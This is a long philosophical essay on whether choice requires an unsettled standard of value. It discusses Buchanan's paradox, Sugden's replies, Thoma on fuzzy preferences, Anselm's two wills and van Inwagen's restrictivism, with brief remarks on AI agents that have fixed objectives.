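# Whether Choice Requires an Unsettled Standard of Value, and What Follows for Agents with Fixed Objectives

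## What it means for a standard of value to be settled

A standard of value is whatever an agent uses to rank its options, such as a utility function, a set of reasons or a set of ends. Economists, philosophers and decision theorists disagree about whether an agent can choose if its values already rank every option. Some hold that such an agent has nothing left to choose and only calculates. Others reply that an agent would have no basis for choosing without a fixed standard, or that choosing is just comparing options and acting on the result. The dispute applies to people with firm convictions as much as to machines that maximise a number, and much of it depends on what "already rank" means.

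### A complete ranking

Vera, a newly qualified vet, has three job offers: working in a city practice, doing research at a university, and inspecting a slaughterhouse. Suppose first that she ranks them in that order. Most philosophers use "prefer" to mean judging one option more desirable than another. To be indifferent between two options is to judge them equally desirable.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives two conditions for preferences to form an ordering. Completeness requires that, of any two options, Vera prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if she likes the practice at least as much as the university, and the university at least as much as the slaughterhouse, then she likes the practice at least as much as the slaughterhouse. A common defence of transitivity is that violating it can lead to a sure loss. Someone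 who prefers the practice to the university, the university to the slaughterhouse and the slaughterhouse to the practice would pay a little for each swap to a job she prefers. After three swaps she would be back in her original job with less money.

When both conditions hold over a finite set of options, a utility function can represent the ranking by assigning each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 would represent Vera's ranking, and so would 900, 2 and 1, because so far only their order matters.

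The gaps between the numbers begin to matter once there is risk. Suppose the practice can hire Vera only if a merger goes through, which has a probability of 0.6. If it fails, the university will have found someone else and only the slaughterhouse will be left. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each weighted by its probability given the act:

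EU(A) = Σ P(o, given A) × U(o), summed over every possible outcome o

Let the slaughterhouse have utility 0 and the practice 10. To place the university between them, Vera can use a method that Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later developed. She asks herself what chance of the practice, with the slaughterhouse as the alternative, would be exactly as good as the university for certain. If her answer is 70 per cent, the university has utility 7. Waiting gives her a 60 per cent chance of the practice and is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so she should take the university post. If her answer is 50 per cent, the university has utility 5 and she should wait, even though she ranks the three jobs in the same order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* makes the same point with a walker deciding whether to carry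 an umbrella. Two utility functions that rank the outcomes in the same order lead to opposite decisions. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, does not change which option is best.

In this version of the story, Vera's standard is settled, meaning that it already fixes how every pair of options compares before she deliberates. She may not know the answer yet, since she may still have rents and train fares to add up. Two jobs may also tie for best, with a utility of 7 each, but the standard is still settled because a tie is a definite comparison.

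A settled standard also doesn't have to be permanent. Next year, Vera may rethink what she wants from work. A fixed objective, by contrast, is a utility function or other goal that the agent's own deliberation cannot change. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes one in self-driving car software. Engineers set weights for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, a cost function adds up the weighted terms, and the planner picks the trajectory with the best score.

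### Two jobs that she cannot rank

Now suppose Vera still puts the slaughterhouse last but has no preference between the other two. The practice would pay her £45,000 and have her see animals and their owners every day. The university would pay £40,000 and let her study one disease for years. She has visited both and asked all her questions. Are the two jobs tied?

A small improvement to one offer shows whether the two jobs are equal or unranked. The university raises its offer to £41,000. Vera prefers the new offer to the original one, but she still does not prefer it to the practice. If the practice and the original university post had been equal, both would have had the same utility, say 7. The extra £1,000 would have raised the university post to, say, 7.1, and she would now prefer it to the practice. She does not, so the two were not equal, and since neither was better, they are unranked.

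No utility function can represent Vera's preferences. She does not prefer the practice to either university post, or either post to the practice, so a utility function would have to give all three the same number. But she prefers the improved post to the original, so the function would also have to give the improved post a higher number.

Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, makes the argument with lemon sorbet and apple pie. A dollop of whipped cream makes the pie tastier without making it tastier than the sorbet. She insists that every step compare the options in the same respect, here how they taste to you now, because otherwise the improvement might add something irrelevant. Taste also suits her purpose because people have authority over what tastes better to them, so it is hard to attribute the result to a fact they have missed. Leonard Savage had already used the test's premises in 1954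 to tell preference from indifference, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the best-known example, a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, to Joseph Raz in 1986. The size of the improvement matters, since another £40,000 might well win Vera over. Options can therefore be unranked without being beyond all comparison.

Many authors call such options incommensurable, though some, including Chang, reserve that word for options that lack a common unit of measurement. They also disagree about whether the test's result is due to ignorance of how the options compare, vagueness in the word "better", or the options being what Chang calls *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal.

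An economist who identifies preference with choice behaviour would object to the whole description. On that reading, Vera prefers whichever job she takes, and since she has to take one, completeness holds automatically. Every standard is then settled by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers and decision theorists instead treat preference as a judgement that explains choice. The dispute about settled standards depends on their reading, because only on that reading can someone take a job without having preferred it.

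Vera's ranking is incomplete, but it still places the improved university post above the original one and the slaughterhouse at the bottom. The practice could go in any of five places: above both university posts, level with the better one, between them, level with the worse one, or below both. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, require that incomplete preferences can be completed without breaking any other requirement of rationality. Vera's preferences pass this test because each of the five placings yields a complete and transitive ranking. Her current standard allows all five without selecting one. Incomplete preferences can still be treated mathematically. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) built a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory that does not assume completeness.

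A choice between unranked options is a hard choice, and Vera can make it in two ways. She can pick, which means taking one job when no reason favours it over the other, perhaps by tossing a coin. Or she can resolve the choice, which means coming to prefer one job through deliberation. Wang adds that a person can do this without learning anything new about the options. To him, picking seems entirely appropriate for choosing between leisure time in Lisbon and in Barcelona, but out of place for the student in Jean-Paul Sartre's example, who must either join the Free French or stay with his elderly mother.

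### Three kinds of openness

Calling a choice "open" can mean several things. A definition in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives* (Kapitan 1986) helps to separate them. A state of affairs is contingent relative to a set of conditions when neither it nor its negation follows from those conditions. Whether a choice is open therefore depends on which conditions the set includes.

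A choice is physically open if more than one act can still occur, given everything that has happened so far and the laws of nature. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws together fix everything that happens, so if determinism is true, no choice is physically open.

If we consider only what Vera believes and takes for granted, the issue is epistemic openness, meaning that she does not yet know which job she will take. Kapitan's example is a hiker at a fork in the path who cannot say which branch he will follow, because he has not made up his mind and is aware of nothing that will cause him to take either. Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, adopts a stricter formula from the philosopher Derk Pereboom. To deliberate rationally about an option, an agent must not be certain that she will take it or that she will not, and she must not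 believe that taking it conflicts with anything she treats as given. Pereboom calls the things she treats as given "settled" for her, but he uses the word for propositions about the world, which is unrelated to a standard of value being settled.

Finally, Kapitan's definition can be applied to Vera's standard, which is unsettled if, for some pair of jobs, no comparison follows from the standard and a true description of each job. Kapitan did not apply his definition to values, but it carries over easily, provided the question is how the jobs compare and not which one Vera will take. If two jobs tie, it is still open which one she will take, but the comparison is not open, because it follows from her standard that the jobs are equally good.

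Any one of these can be open while the other two are closed. Suppose determinism is true and Vera's standard is complete, but she has not finished the sums on salary, rent and travel. Her act is physically fixed and her standard already implies which job is better, so the only openness left is epistemic: she does not know which job she will take. Caruso gives a real example of such ignorance under determinism, or at least under belief in it. One morning he weighed up what to wear, believing that prior causes determined his decision but not knowing which shirt he would put on.

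Physical openness can occur on its own. Suppose Vera finishes her calculations, the university comes out ahead, and she is certain that she will accept. If the laws of nature involve chance, there may still be a tiny probability that she does something else. She can remain certain despite this, just as someone can remain confident that a reliable friend will turn up for lunch.

In the remaining case, which is the important one for the dispute, determinism is true and Vera cannot rank the practice and the university. She knows that she always takes the first offer when she is torn, and the university wrote first, so she knows she will end up there. Her choice is determined and she knows what it will be, but her standard still ranks neither job above the other. Some philosophers would deny that a person with this much foresight is still deliberating, but even if they are right, her ranking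 has a gap.

A person may also feel unsettled because she has not yet decided what to do. *Blameworthiness, Willings, and Practical Decisions* describes a practical decision as a momentary mental act of forming an intention, which resolves a "prior felt unsettledness about what to do". Vera can feel unsettled in this way even when her ranking is complete and the university is at the top, because she has not yet decided to go. The feeling is therefore poor evidence that her standard is unsettled.

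### What the dispute is about

The question is whether an agent chooses only if her standard of value leaves some of her options unranked before she deliberates. The alternatives are that epistemic openness is enough, that choice requires physical openness, and that it requires no openness.

The economist James Buchanan thought that people who already know what they want behave in a "purely mechanical" way, according to Econlib's *A Liberty Classics Book Review of What Should Economists Do?* *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis* describes the disagreement over the other two kinds of openness. Richard Taylor and Carl Ginet held that deliberating commits a person to believing in a freedom that determinism would rule out, while Daniel Dennett and Kapitan held that it presupposes only epistemic openness. These are claims about what a deliberator must believe, and showing that the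 belief must be true takes a further argument. Textbook decision theory comes closest to requiring no openness at all. In its usual form, an agent's beliefs and values completely determine what she does, and what she does still counts as a choice.

The demand for an unsettled standard also has a strict and a looser version. On the strict version, the standard must be unsettled in every single choice. Vera then does not choose when she accepts £41,000 for the university post over £40,000 for the same post, because her standard never left that comparison open. On the looser version, she chooses even in easy cases as long as she settled the standard herself earlier. Only the strict version conflicts with ordinary speech, but defenders of the looser one have to explain how a person settles a standard and whether doing so is itself a choice.

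### Choosing, choosing freely and being responsible

Much of the relevant literature is about free will or moral responsibility, and its conclusions do not automatically apply to choice. Suppose a creditor threatens Vera's family unless she takes the slaughterhouse job. She weighs the threat against her other offers and takes the job. She seems to have chosen, since she compared her options and acted on the comparison. But *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) notes that it is generally agreed that a person who acts under coercion does not act freely and is not morally responsible for what she does.

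Freedom adds control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) describes free will as a power over one's choices and actions that makes them "up to" the agent. The two common accounts of that phrase are that she could have done otherwise and that she is the source of what she does. To be responsible, in the sense most often at issue, is to deserve praise or blame.

In Frankfurt's best-known example, a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. If Jones is about to decide on anything else, Black will intervene with a threat, a potion or direct interference with his brain. Jones decides on the action for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black's readiness to intervene played no part in what he did. If the example works, anyone who thinks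 that free choice requires alternatives has to accept that a person can be responsible for something he did not freely choose.

An agent can also have free will without being morally responsible. The 2026 version of *Can AI systems have free will?* counts an agent as having free will if it can act intentionally, can choose among alternatives that are really available to it, and causally controls what it then does. The earlier version, List (2025), argues that the test should not be whether a system's algorithms are indeterministic or its behaviour unpredictable. Some non-human animals could meet all three conditions and still not be morally responsible, because they largely lack the capacity for moral thought. On this account, showing that an agent with a fixed objective deserves no blame would leave open whether it has free will and whether it chooses.

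Other philosophers define free will as the strongest kind of control that moral responsibility requires, whatever that turns out to be. On this definition, a case about blame is direct evidence about freedom but not about choosing, because a person under threat can compare her options and act on the comparison without being to blame for the result.

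## The economists' case that a complete utility function leaves no choice

### Buchanan's paradox

James Buchanan's remark about "purely mechanical" behaviour comes from "What Should Economists Do?", his presidential address to the Southern Economic Association, published in 1964. He was attacking Lionel Robbins's definition of economics as the study of how people use scarce means with alternative uses to reach their ends. According to the Fraser Institute's *What Should Economists Do—and Not Do?* (2023), Buchanan thought this approach had led economists into two mistakes. They treated a society as one person with one set of preferences, and they assumed that each individual has a fixed utility function and knows it completely.

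Buchanan states his objection to the second assumption as a paradox, which the economist Robert Sugden quotes in *What should economists do now?* If an agent's utility function is "fully defined in advance", she has no decision to make and no alternatives to weigh. If it is not wholly defined, "choice becomes real, and decisions become unpredictable mental events". Economists can therefore predict what people do only when they are not really choosing. Buchanan added that if he knows what he wants, "a computer can make all of my choices for me". If he does not know, no computer could work out his utility function, because there isn't one.

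The Fraser Institute illustrates the first half with someone who is certain that a peach will please her more than a pear, and so acts mechanically when she takes the peach. It also points out that people say "it's not much of a choice" when they can pay either $5 or $6 for the same glass of beer. That phrase is weak evidence, though, because people also use it for choices that are merely easy.

Buchanan went further in a short 1982 note, *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence*. He argued that if people had utility functions before they chose, there would be "no genuine choice behavior on the part of anyone". He thought people instead generate these functions by choosing. Once a person has made a series of decisions, an observer can write down a function that she acted as if she were maximising, but the function did not exist beforehand. Buchanan was responding to economists, who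 often say that a planner who knew everyone's utility function and the available resources could produce by command whatever a market would produce by trade. On his account, even an omniscient planner could not know those functions before people made their choices.

He also had a political reason to care about this. If a person's utility function exists separately from her choices, it is a factual question whether she or an official can better identify what is best for her, and the answer might be the official.

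### Where the idea came from

Buchanan had studied at Chicago under Frank Knight, who had questioned decades earlier whether economists could take people's wants as given facts. In *Ethics and the Economic Interpretation*, Knight (1922) argued that a science needs a subject matter that will "stay put", but that wants by nature change and grow. He thought the ordinary person chiefly wants "more, and better wants". Someone who compares his wants to decide how to act soon starts criticising his own standards, which Knight thought very different from "the comparison of given magnitudes".

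Knight's two observations support different conclusions. A person's wants may change every year and still rank all her options on any given day. Knight had more or less conceded this a year earlier in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, where he called it artificial to see life as the pursuit of things people really want, but allowed that the description seems to fit an individual "if the time is short enough". Most decisions take only a short time, so Buchanan needs Knight's other observation, that people criticise their standards while deliberating.

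In the same book, Knight also suggests that people take up goals such as getting an education or making money "more or less at random", and that a goal then becomes an absolute value for them, as winning does for players in a game. This fits Buchanan's argument less well. If Knight is right, a standard may start out unsettled and then stay settled for as long as the game lasts, yet chess players who have no doubt that they want to win still seem to choose their moves.

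Buchanan's other source was the English economist G. L. S. Shackle, whom he was reading in the late 1970s. "When a person decides he innovates", Shackle wrote in 1961, in a passage that *The Kaleidic Economics of G.L.S. Shackle* reproduces. He meant that each decision begins something new, and that even someone who knew everything about the world before a decision could not deduce what it would be like afterward.

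Shackle had a separate argument about consequences. People choose among outcomes that they imagine, and they cannot know which outcome will follow which act. Probabilities don't solve the problem, in his view, because a person can assign them meaningfully only to a complete list of possible outcomes, and nobody can complete the list. (Frederic Schick later took up another of Shackle's problems, which concerns whether a person can know his own decision in advance.)

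Uncertainty about consequences differs from openness in a person's values. Suppose Vera, the vet with three job offers, has a utility function that ranks every life she could lead, but she cannot list everything that might happen to her at the university. A computer could not choose for her, because it would lack the facts. Now suppose she knows exactly how each job would turn out and still cannot rank the practice and the university. A computer would then have all the facts but no complete ranking to apply to them.

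Shackle's argument about incomplete lists covers only the first case. It gives no reason to think that Vera's values must be open. Nor did Shackle think that more uncertainty always makes for more choice. He wrote that choosing among acts would be pointless if no act influenced what came next. Buchanan tended to treat the two kinds of openness as the same. In 1979 he wrote that choice requires uncertainty "for its very meaning", without distinguishing uncertainty about results from uncertainty about what is worth having.

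### Wanting liberty in order to become someone

The two coincide in one case, when what a person cannot foresee is what she will come to value. Buchanan discussed this case in his 1979 essay "Natural and Artifactual Man". By "natural man" he meant a creature whose behaviour follows from its genes and surroundings, and he compares this creature to his dog in a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017). Artifactual man makes himself what he is through his choices.

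Buchanan's main example was spending on education. Economists usually describe it as an investment, in which a student gives up time and money now for a higher income later. Buchanan thought the metaphor was wrong because it assumes that the person who makes the sacrifice is the same person who later benefits. In the extracts in Cafe Hayek's *Buchanan on Becoming* (2011), he writes that someone who acquires knowledge is "investing in becoming a different person" and must end up with a different utility function. He also gave the example of learning to appreciate music, since study and practice change what a listener enjoys.

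Buchanan concluded that a man wants liberty "to become the man he wants to become", and wants it precisely because he does not yet know who that will be. On the orthodox view, people want liberty because it helps them get what they already prefer. Buchanan also approved of people who bind their future selves irrevocably, or who authorise others to coerce them later. He linked freedom to responsibility, because he thought a person could not take credit for results that others could have predicted from his genes and upbringing.

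A defender of complete utility functions can accept that education changes a student's tastes. Her preferences may already range over whole lives, including the tastes she would have in each, and she may rank the life in which she loves string quartets above the one in which they bore her. Buchanan's point that she cannot fully foresee what it will be like to be that other person doesn't refute this, because it concerns her knowledge of the outcome rather than her preferences. To refute it, he needs his "more radical notion" that individuals have no well-defined objectives independent of their choices. Many students could not say how they rank the people they might become, which makes this notion plausible but does not prove it.

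### The argument in steps

Buchanan did not set out his argument formally, but it can be put like this:

1. If an agent's utility function is fully defined before she deliberates, the function and her circumstances determine which option she takes.
2. If they determine which option she takes, a computer with a description of both could work out the option for her.
3. If a computer could work it out for her, she does not choose it.
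4. So an agent whose utility function is fully defined in advance does not choose.
5. People do choose.
6. So people's utility functions are not fully defined in advance.

The first premise needs some repair because two options may tie for best, and a weak-willed person may take an option she ranks lower. It also does not apply when economists use a utility function only to describe behaviour, since a description of what Vera does cannot determine what she does. Buchanan could answer these objections by limiting the argument to agents who always take the single option their values rank highest.

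The weak step is the third premise, which moves from "her utility function determined it" to "she did not choose it". Some of its appeal comes from the words "for me" in the remark about the computer. A friend who knows Vera's tastes could order dinner for her while she parks the car. But if she arrives in time and orders for herself, nobody else has chosen the meal, and her order depends on her tastes just as it would if she had no such friend.

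To say that Vera's utility function determined her act is to say that she took the option she most wanted, given her beliefs. That sounds more like a description of choosing than a reason to deny that she chose. The general worry about determinism, that no determined act can be a choice, applies just as much to an agent with gaps in her values if brain chemistry determines how she fills them, so it gives no special reason to worry about complete utility functions.

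Buchanan himself supported the step by arguing that an agent with a fully defined function has nothing to weigh. This is true only if she also knows how the function ranks her options. Until Vera finishes her sums, she still has plenty to weigh. The paradox begins with defined functions, while the remark about the computer concerns people who know what they want. Neither covers an agent who has a complete standard but has not yet worked out what it implies.

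A defender could instead make the third premise true by defining "choose" as settling a comparison that one's standard left open. But then the fifth premise is no longer obvious. Everyone agrees that people choose their lunch, but Buchanan would have to show that they settle an open question of value when they do.

His complaint is still partly right. An agent with a complete standard can discover how her options compare and act on that, but she has no say in how they compare while she deliberates. If having that say is what makes choice valuable, a complete utility function leaves out something important, but it doesn't follow that she isn't choosing.

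### Sugden's coffee

Sugden is a sympathetic critic. He spent a summer at Buchanan's research centre in 1977, and he shares Buchanan's view that economists should care more about people's opportunities than about satisfying their supposed preferences. But he thinks Buchanan was wrong to tie autonomy to unpredictability.

Sugden's counterexample is his own behaviour. Over five years he had faced hundreds of choices that included both coffee and Coke. He had taken coffee hundreds of times and, he is fairly sure, never Coke. He likes the taste of coffee and doesn't much like the taste of Coke, for reasons that may well be physiological. Anyone who knew this could have predicted what he would drink, yet he felt no compulsion. Each time, it seemed to him that he could have had a Coke and just did not want one. Sugden understands autonomy as this "sense of volition", a person's perception of herself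 as the cause of her actions and as able to do what she in fact chooses not to do.

A follower of Buchanan could object that a feeling proves little, since a hypnotised person might also feel that he was acting freely. The objection is fair, because the example shows that a predictable act can feel like a choice, and it would take a further argument to show that it is one. But Buchanan would still need to explain what the first coffee involved that the latest one did not. And if Sugden chooses coffee even though his tastes already rank it above Coke, it is hard to see why he would stop choosing if he had a complete utility function, which would rank every other pair of drinks as well.

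He has a similar reply about education. When he went to university at eighteen, he was excited to be free of parents and schoolteachers, looked forward to new intellectual challenges, and expected a degree to lead to a fulfilling career and a comfortable income. He does not remember trying to change his preferences. If someone had told him he ought to improve them, he could reasonably have answered that this was for him to decide. He had good reasons to value his liberty even though he was not trying to create a new self.

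The rest of his reply is about politics. Sugden and Buchanan are both contractarians, who think a case for liberty must show each citizen that liberty serves her interests as she understands them. If liberty is valuable because human choices are unpredictable, someone who believes her own choices are predictable has no reason to want it. If it is valuable because it lets people remake themselves, someone who is content with her tastes has no reason either.

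Sugden thinks that planners could exploit this. People who accept that autonomy requires unpredictability could easily come to treat those with stable habits as "merely natural animals for whom liberty serves no purpose", and people who accept that the point of liberty is self-improvement could easily come to discount the liberty of those who don't try to improve. And if everyone has a planning self that wants to restrain an impulsive one, as Odysseus wanted his crew to restrain him when he heard the Sirens, officials may suppose that their fellow citizens secretly want restrictions.

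Sugden does not accuse Buchanan of favouring any of this. He suggests that Buchanan should have offered self-creation as his personal picture of a good society, and kept it separate from the case for liberty that he addressed to every citizen. Sugden himself can want Coke to stay on the menu because he may want one some day, even though he doesn't want one now.

The political argument shows that Buchanan's account of liberty could harm the people he wanted to protect, but his account of choice could still be true, since true theories can also be abused. Only the coffee example bears on choice.

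### Preferences that depend on the question

Buchanan's claim about what people are like has better support than his claim about what choice requires. Sugden (2005), in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, describes an experiment by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec. They played people an annoying sound and asked whether, hypothetically, they would listen to it again for a certain payment. The participants knew that the payment came from the first three digits of their own social security number, so 356 became $3.56. They then stated the lowest payment they would accept to hear the sound for various lengths of time. The experimenters drew a price at random, and anyone who had been willing to listen at that price had to do so and received the money. Because a participant's answer did not affect the price, she had nothing to gain by exaggerating.

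People whose social security numbers were above the median asked for 60 per cent more than people whose numbers were below it. Both groups had already heard the sound, so they knew what it would be like, and they knew that the digits had nothing to do with it.

Other experiments support the same conclusion. People who face the same choice between two options twice within a few minutes change their answer about 25 per cent of the time. Rizzo (2013), in *James M. Buchanan*, describes a preference reversal experiment with two bets, one with a small chance of a large prize and the other with a large chance of a small prize. People put a higher money value on the first bet but choose the second when offered both.

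Some of these results are weaker evidence against settled standards than others. Someone who switches between two options may rank them equally or may have made a mistake. Some economists think that most of the anomalies are errors, and that people have stable preferences which they discover with experience. Sugden reports that the evidence is mixed, because some anomalies become less common as people gain experience and others persist. People may also form a different complete ranking in each context, in which case their standards change but each is settled while it lasts.

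The experiment with the annoying sound is harder to explain as a series of errors. Sugden imagines two participants, Alan and Betty. Alan's number begins with 204 and he asks for $3.55, while Betty's begins with 835 and she asks for $5.76. Neither answer is irrational in itself, nothing about the sound makes either price the correct one, and there may be no true price to discover.

### Thoma's argument against purifying preferences

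Many behavioural economists respond to such findings with what their critics call preference purification. They try to work out what a person would prefer if she were consistent, and use those preferences to measure how well off she is. The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, argues that this often cannot work even in principle. She grants for the sake of argument that expected utility theory is correct about what rational people should prefer. But she objects that people's attitudes are often fuzzy, and that neither the theory nor the attitudes themselves determine how to make them precise.

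She gives the example of someone looking for a flat who cares about size, commuting time and closeness to nature:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | small | medium | close |
| D | medium | short | far |
| E | large | long | medium |

If he prefers whichever flat is better in more respects, he will prefer D to C for its size and commute, E to D for its size and surroundings, and C to E for its commute and surroundings. His preferences then form a circle. Rationality requires him to break the circle, but he can do so in more than one way. His view of how much extra commuting a bigger flat is worth may not be exact enough to settle which way is right.

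Attitudes to risk can be fuzzy too. Thoma uses a puzzle that Maurice Allais published in 1953, with the prizes adjusted for inflation. In the first choice, a person can take €250 million for certain, or a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of €250 million, a 10 per cent chance of €1.25 billion and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. In the second, she can take an 11 per cent chance of €250 million or a 10 per cent chance of €1.25 billion. Many people take the certain €250 million in the first choice and the chance of €1.25 billion in the second.

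Expected utility theory rules out this combination if money is all they care about. In each choice, 89 of the tickets pay the same whichever option they take, so only the other 11 should matter. Those 11 tickets offer the same prizes in both choices. A person can become consistent by being more cautious in the second choice or bolder in the first. Thoma hypothesizes that there is often no psychological fact about which of these reflects the person's real attitude to risk.

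The fallacy is to infer that, because a person ought to have precise preferences, some particular set of them already measures her welfare. A club may require every member to take one locker even though there is no particular locker that a new member ought to take. Thoma concludes that until a person has made her preferences precise, it may be indeterminate which option is better for her. Thoma thinks some inconsistencies are plain mistakes and don't come from fuzzy preferences. Her case rests on examples that readers are meant to recognise, so it shows how standards can be unsettled but not how often they are.

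Together with the experiments, her argument makes it likely that many people's standards are unsettled for many of their choices. This supports the sixth step of Buchanan's argument, but not the fourth, which says that people with complete utility functions would not be choosing. To support the fourth step, someone would have to show that people whose standards do rank their options fail to choose. In the coffee example, Sugden's standards seem to rank his options, and he still seems to be choosing.

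The experiments also count against the other half of the paradox, that decisions become unpredictable when the utility function is not fully defined. The participants who heard the annoying sound probably had no settled price for it, yet anyone who knew their social security numbers could have predicted which group would ask for more. Sugden points out that behavioural economists have confirmed Buchanan's doubts about fixed preferences in a way Buchanan might not have welcomed. They explain people's choices by psychological causes, and he thought only natural man could be explained that way. Betty's values left the price of the noise open and an irrelevant number determined it, so she had less say in the result than Sugden has when he orders another coffee.

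## The case that a will with one motive is not free

### Anselm's angels

Buchanan doubted that people really choose if their values already rank every option. In the 1080s, Anselm of Canterbury had raised a related doubt about beings who can want only one kind of thing. In his dialogue *On the Fall of the Devil* (*De casu diaboli*), he tries to explain how Satan, whom God made good, could have disobeyed. Angels suit his purpose because, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Anselm* points out, they had one choice to make in a perfect universe, while people face many in a fallen world.

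In chapters 12 to 14, a teacher asks his student to imagine God making an angel in stages. God first gives the angel only a will for happiness, meaning a lasting disposition to want it. The angel cannot help wanting happiness, and it can want nothing else except what seems to lead to it. It would want to be like God if it thought this possible, and it would want the pleasures of animals if the best goods were out of reach. Anselm concludes that its will would be neither just nor unjust, because its wanting comes from God and it has no power to want anything else.

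God then starts again with an angel that has only a will for justice, a disposition to want what is right. This angel never wants anything it shouldn't, but Anselm still doesn't call it just, because it too wills by necessity.

In the final version, God gives the angel both a will for happiness and a will for justice. The will for justice restrains the desire for happiness, but the angel can still want more than it should, so it can now deserve credit for its restraint. Satan also had both wills. According to Wood's *Anselm of Canterbury on the fall of the devil* (2016), he wanted a real good that Anselm does not identify and that God later gave to the angels who obeyed. Satan gave up justice to pursue it at once.

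The blog essay *Anselm's 'On the Fall of the Devil' and the Will for Happiness* (2013) presents Anselm's argument as one about freedom, in which a rational creature has free will only if it has two dispositions and can will in accordance with either. But Anselm concludes that angels with only one will could be neither just nor unjust, which is closer to a claim about what philosophers now call moral responsibility.

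### A will that can hold back

The Franciscan philosopher John Duns Scotus, who died in 1308, took over Anselm's distinction and called the two dispositions the affection for advantage and the affection for justice. In a passage that Schumacher (2024) quotes in *The Two-Wills Theory in the Franciscan Tradition*, he explains that they are the same will under two descriptions. If the will were only an appetite guided by the intellect, it would go as strongly as possible towards the best thing the intellect could show it. Because it is also free, "it can hold itself back", either by not willing the thing at all or by willing it less intensely.

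Anselm's angel needs a second thing to want before its will is free. In Scotus's version, this second motive, the affection for justice, also lets a person decline what attracts her most. Scotus thinks a free will ought to use this power to moderate its desire for happiness. Someone who accepted his account could say that even a person with a complete ranking of her options is free, provided she can hold back from choosing the top one.

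Scholars disagree about whether Anselm meant to describe a free choice between motives. On Wood's reading, he did. Neither inclination determines what the angel does, so the angel decides for itself how much weight to give each good. When the student asks why Satan chose as he did, the teacher answers that it was simply because he willed it. Critics think this reading makes Anselm's account of motivation incoherent. If everything the angel wants comes from the two inclinations, it is hard to see what could move it to side with one of them.

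Schumacher does not think Anselm's two wills are natural rivals. On her interpretation, he held that nobody can be happy without willing justly, and that those who pursue happiness at the expense of justice become slaves to the things they desire. She traces Scotus's picture, in which a higher will frees people from their natural desires, to the thirteenth-century Franciscans John of La Rochelle and Alexander of Hales. They had credited a similar theory to the Greek theologian John of Damascus, whom she thinks they also misread. Other historians go further and say that Scotus changed Anselm's theory so much that he in effect rejected it.

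Anselm's dialogue on free will, translated as *Anselm of Canterbury on Free Will*, also makes it hard to read him as holding that freedom requires open alternatives. He denies that freedom is the power to sin or not to sin, because God and the good angels cannot sin and are still free. He defines freedom as the power to keep one's will right for the sake of rightness itself. A will that can't lose its rightness is therefore freer than one that can.

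The imaginary angel with only a will for justice can't go wrong either, yet it isn't even just. One explanation is that it matters where the steadiness comes from. The good angels were once able to fall and did not, so their present steadiness is partly their own doing, and God's comes from nobody else. The imaginary angel's steadiness is entirely someone else's work. Anselm draws a similar distinction between a horse, which follows its appetites willingly but by nature and necessity, and a human being, whose consent comes from himself. If this is what he meant, the angel's problem is that it had no part in acquiring its only motive, and giving it more options would not help.

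Wood thinks Satan's freedom leaves a harder problem unsolved. Suppose a man must either accept a fortune or jump from a twenty-storey window, and he jumps. Being told that he was free to jump would not satisfy us, because we would want to know how jumping could have seemed sensible to him. The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen would question whether a sane man in that position is free to jump.

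### Van Inwagen's argument

Van Inwagen defends incompatibilism, the thesis that if determinism is true, nobody is able to do anything other than what they do. In "When Is the Will Free?" (1989), he argued that incompatibilists must also accept that people are rarely able to do otherwise even if determinism is false. Fischer and Ravizza, in "When the Will Is Free" (1992), call this view restrictivism and set out the argument for it before criticising it.

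The argument uses an operator, N. "Np" means that p is true and that no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p. The rule Beta then allows the following inference:

From Np and N(if p, then q), infer Nq.

For example, no one has a choice about the tilt of the Earth's axis, or about the fact that if the axis tilts as it does, there are seasons. So no one has a choice about there being seasons.

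Van Inwagen first used this rule against the view that people could do otherwise in a deterministic world. Let P₀ be a complete description of the world at some moment before there were people, let L be all the laws of nature, and let P be any truth, such as that Vera accepts the university post. If determinism is true, the argument runs:

1. Necessarily, if P₀, then if L, then P.
2. N(if P₀, then if L, then P), because no one has a choice about a necessary truth.
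3. NP₀, because no one has a choice about the remote past.
4. N(if L, then P), from 2 and 3 by Beta.
5. NL, because no one has a choice about the laws.
6. NP, from 4 and 5 by Beta.

So Vera had no choice about accepting.

For restrictivism, van Inwagen needs a version of the rule that concerns one person at one time. "N(x, p)" means that p is true and x now has no choice about whether p. The rule Beta-prime is:

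From N(x, p) and N(x, if p, then q), infer N(x, q).

He thinks that anyone who accepts Beta should accept this too. He then applies it to an act, A, that a person considers morally indefensible:

1. N(I, I regard A as indefensible).
2. N(I, if I regard A as indefensible, then I am not going to do A).
3. So N(I, I am not going to do A).

It is plausible that people can't change what they think of an act at the moment they are thinking it. The conditional premise needs more support, and van Inwagen derives it from a claim he regards as a necessary truth. The claim is that if someone considers an act indefensible on all the information she has, cannot get any more information, has no desire to do the act, and sees no objection to not doing it, then she is not going to do it. He borrows an example from Daniel Dennett, who had said that he could not torture innocent people for a small sum of money.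 Nothing would physically prevent Dennett from doing it if he chose to, but his character makes him unable to choose it. Van Inwagen says that he could not slander a colleague to keep him from becoming chairman of the tenure committee.

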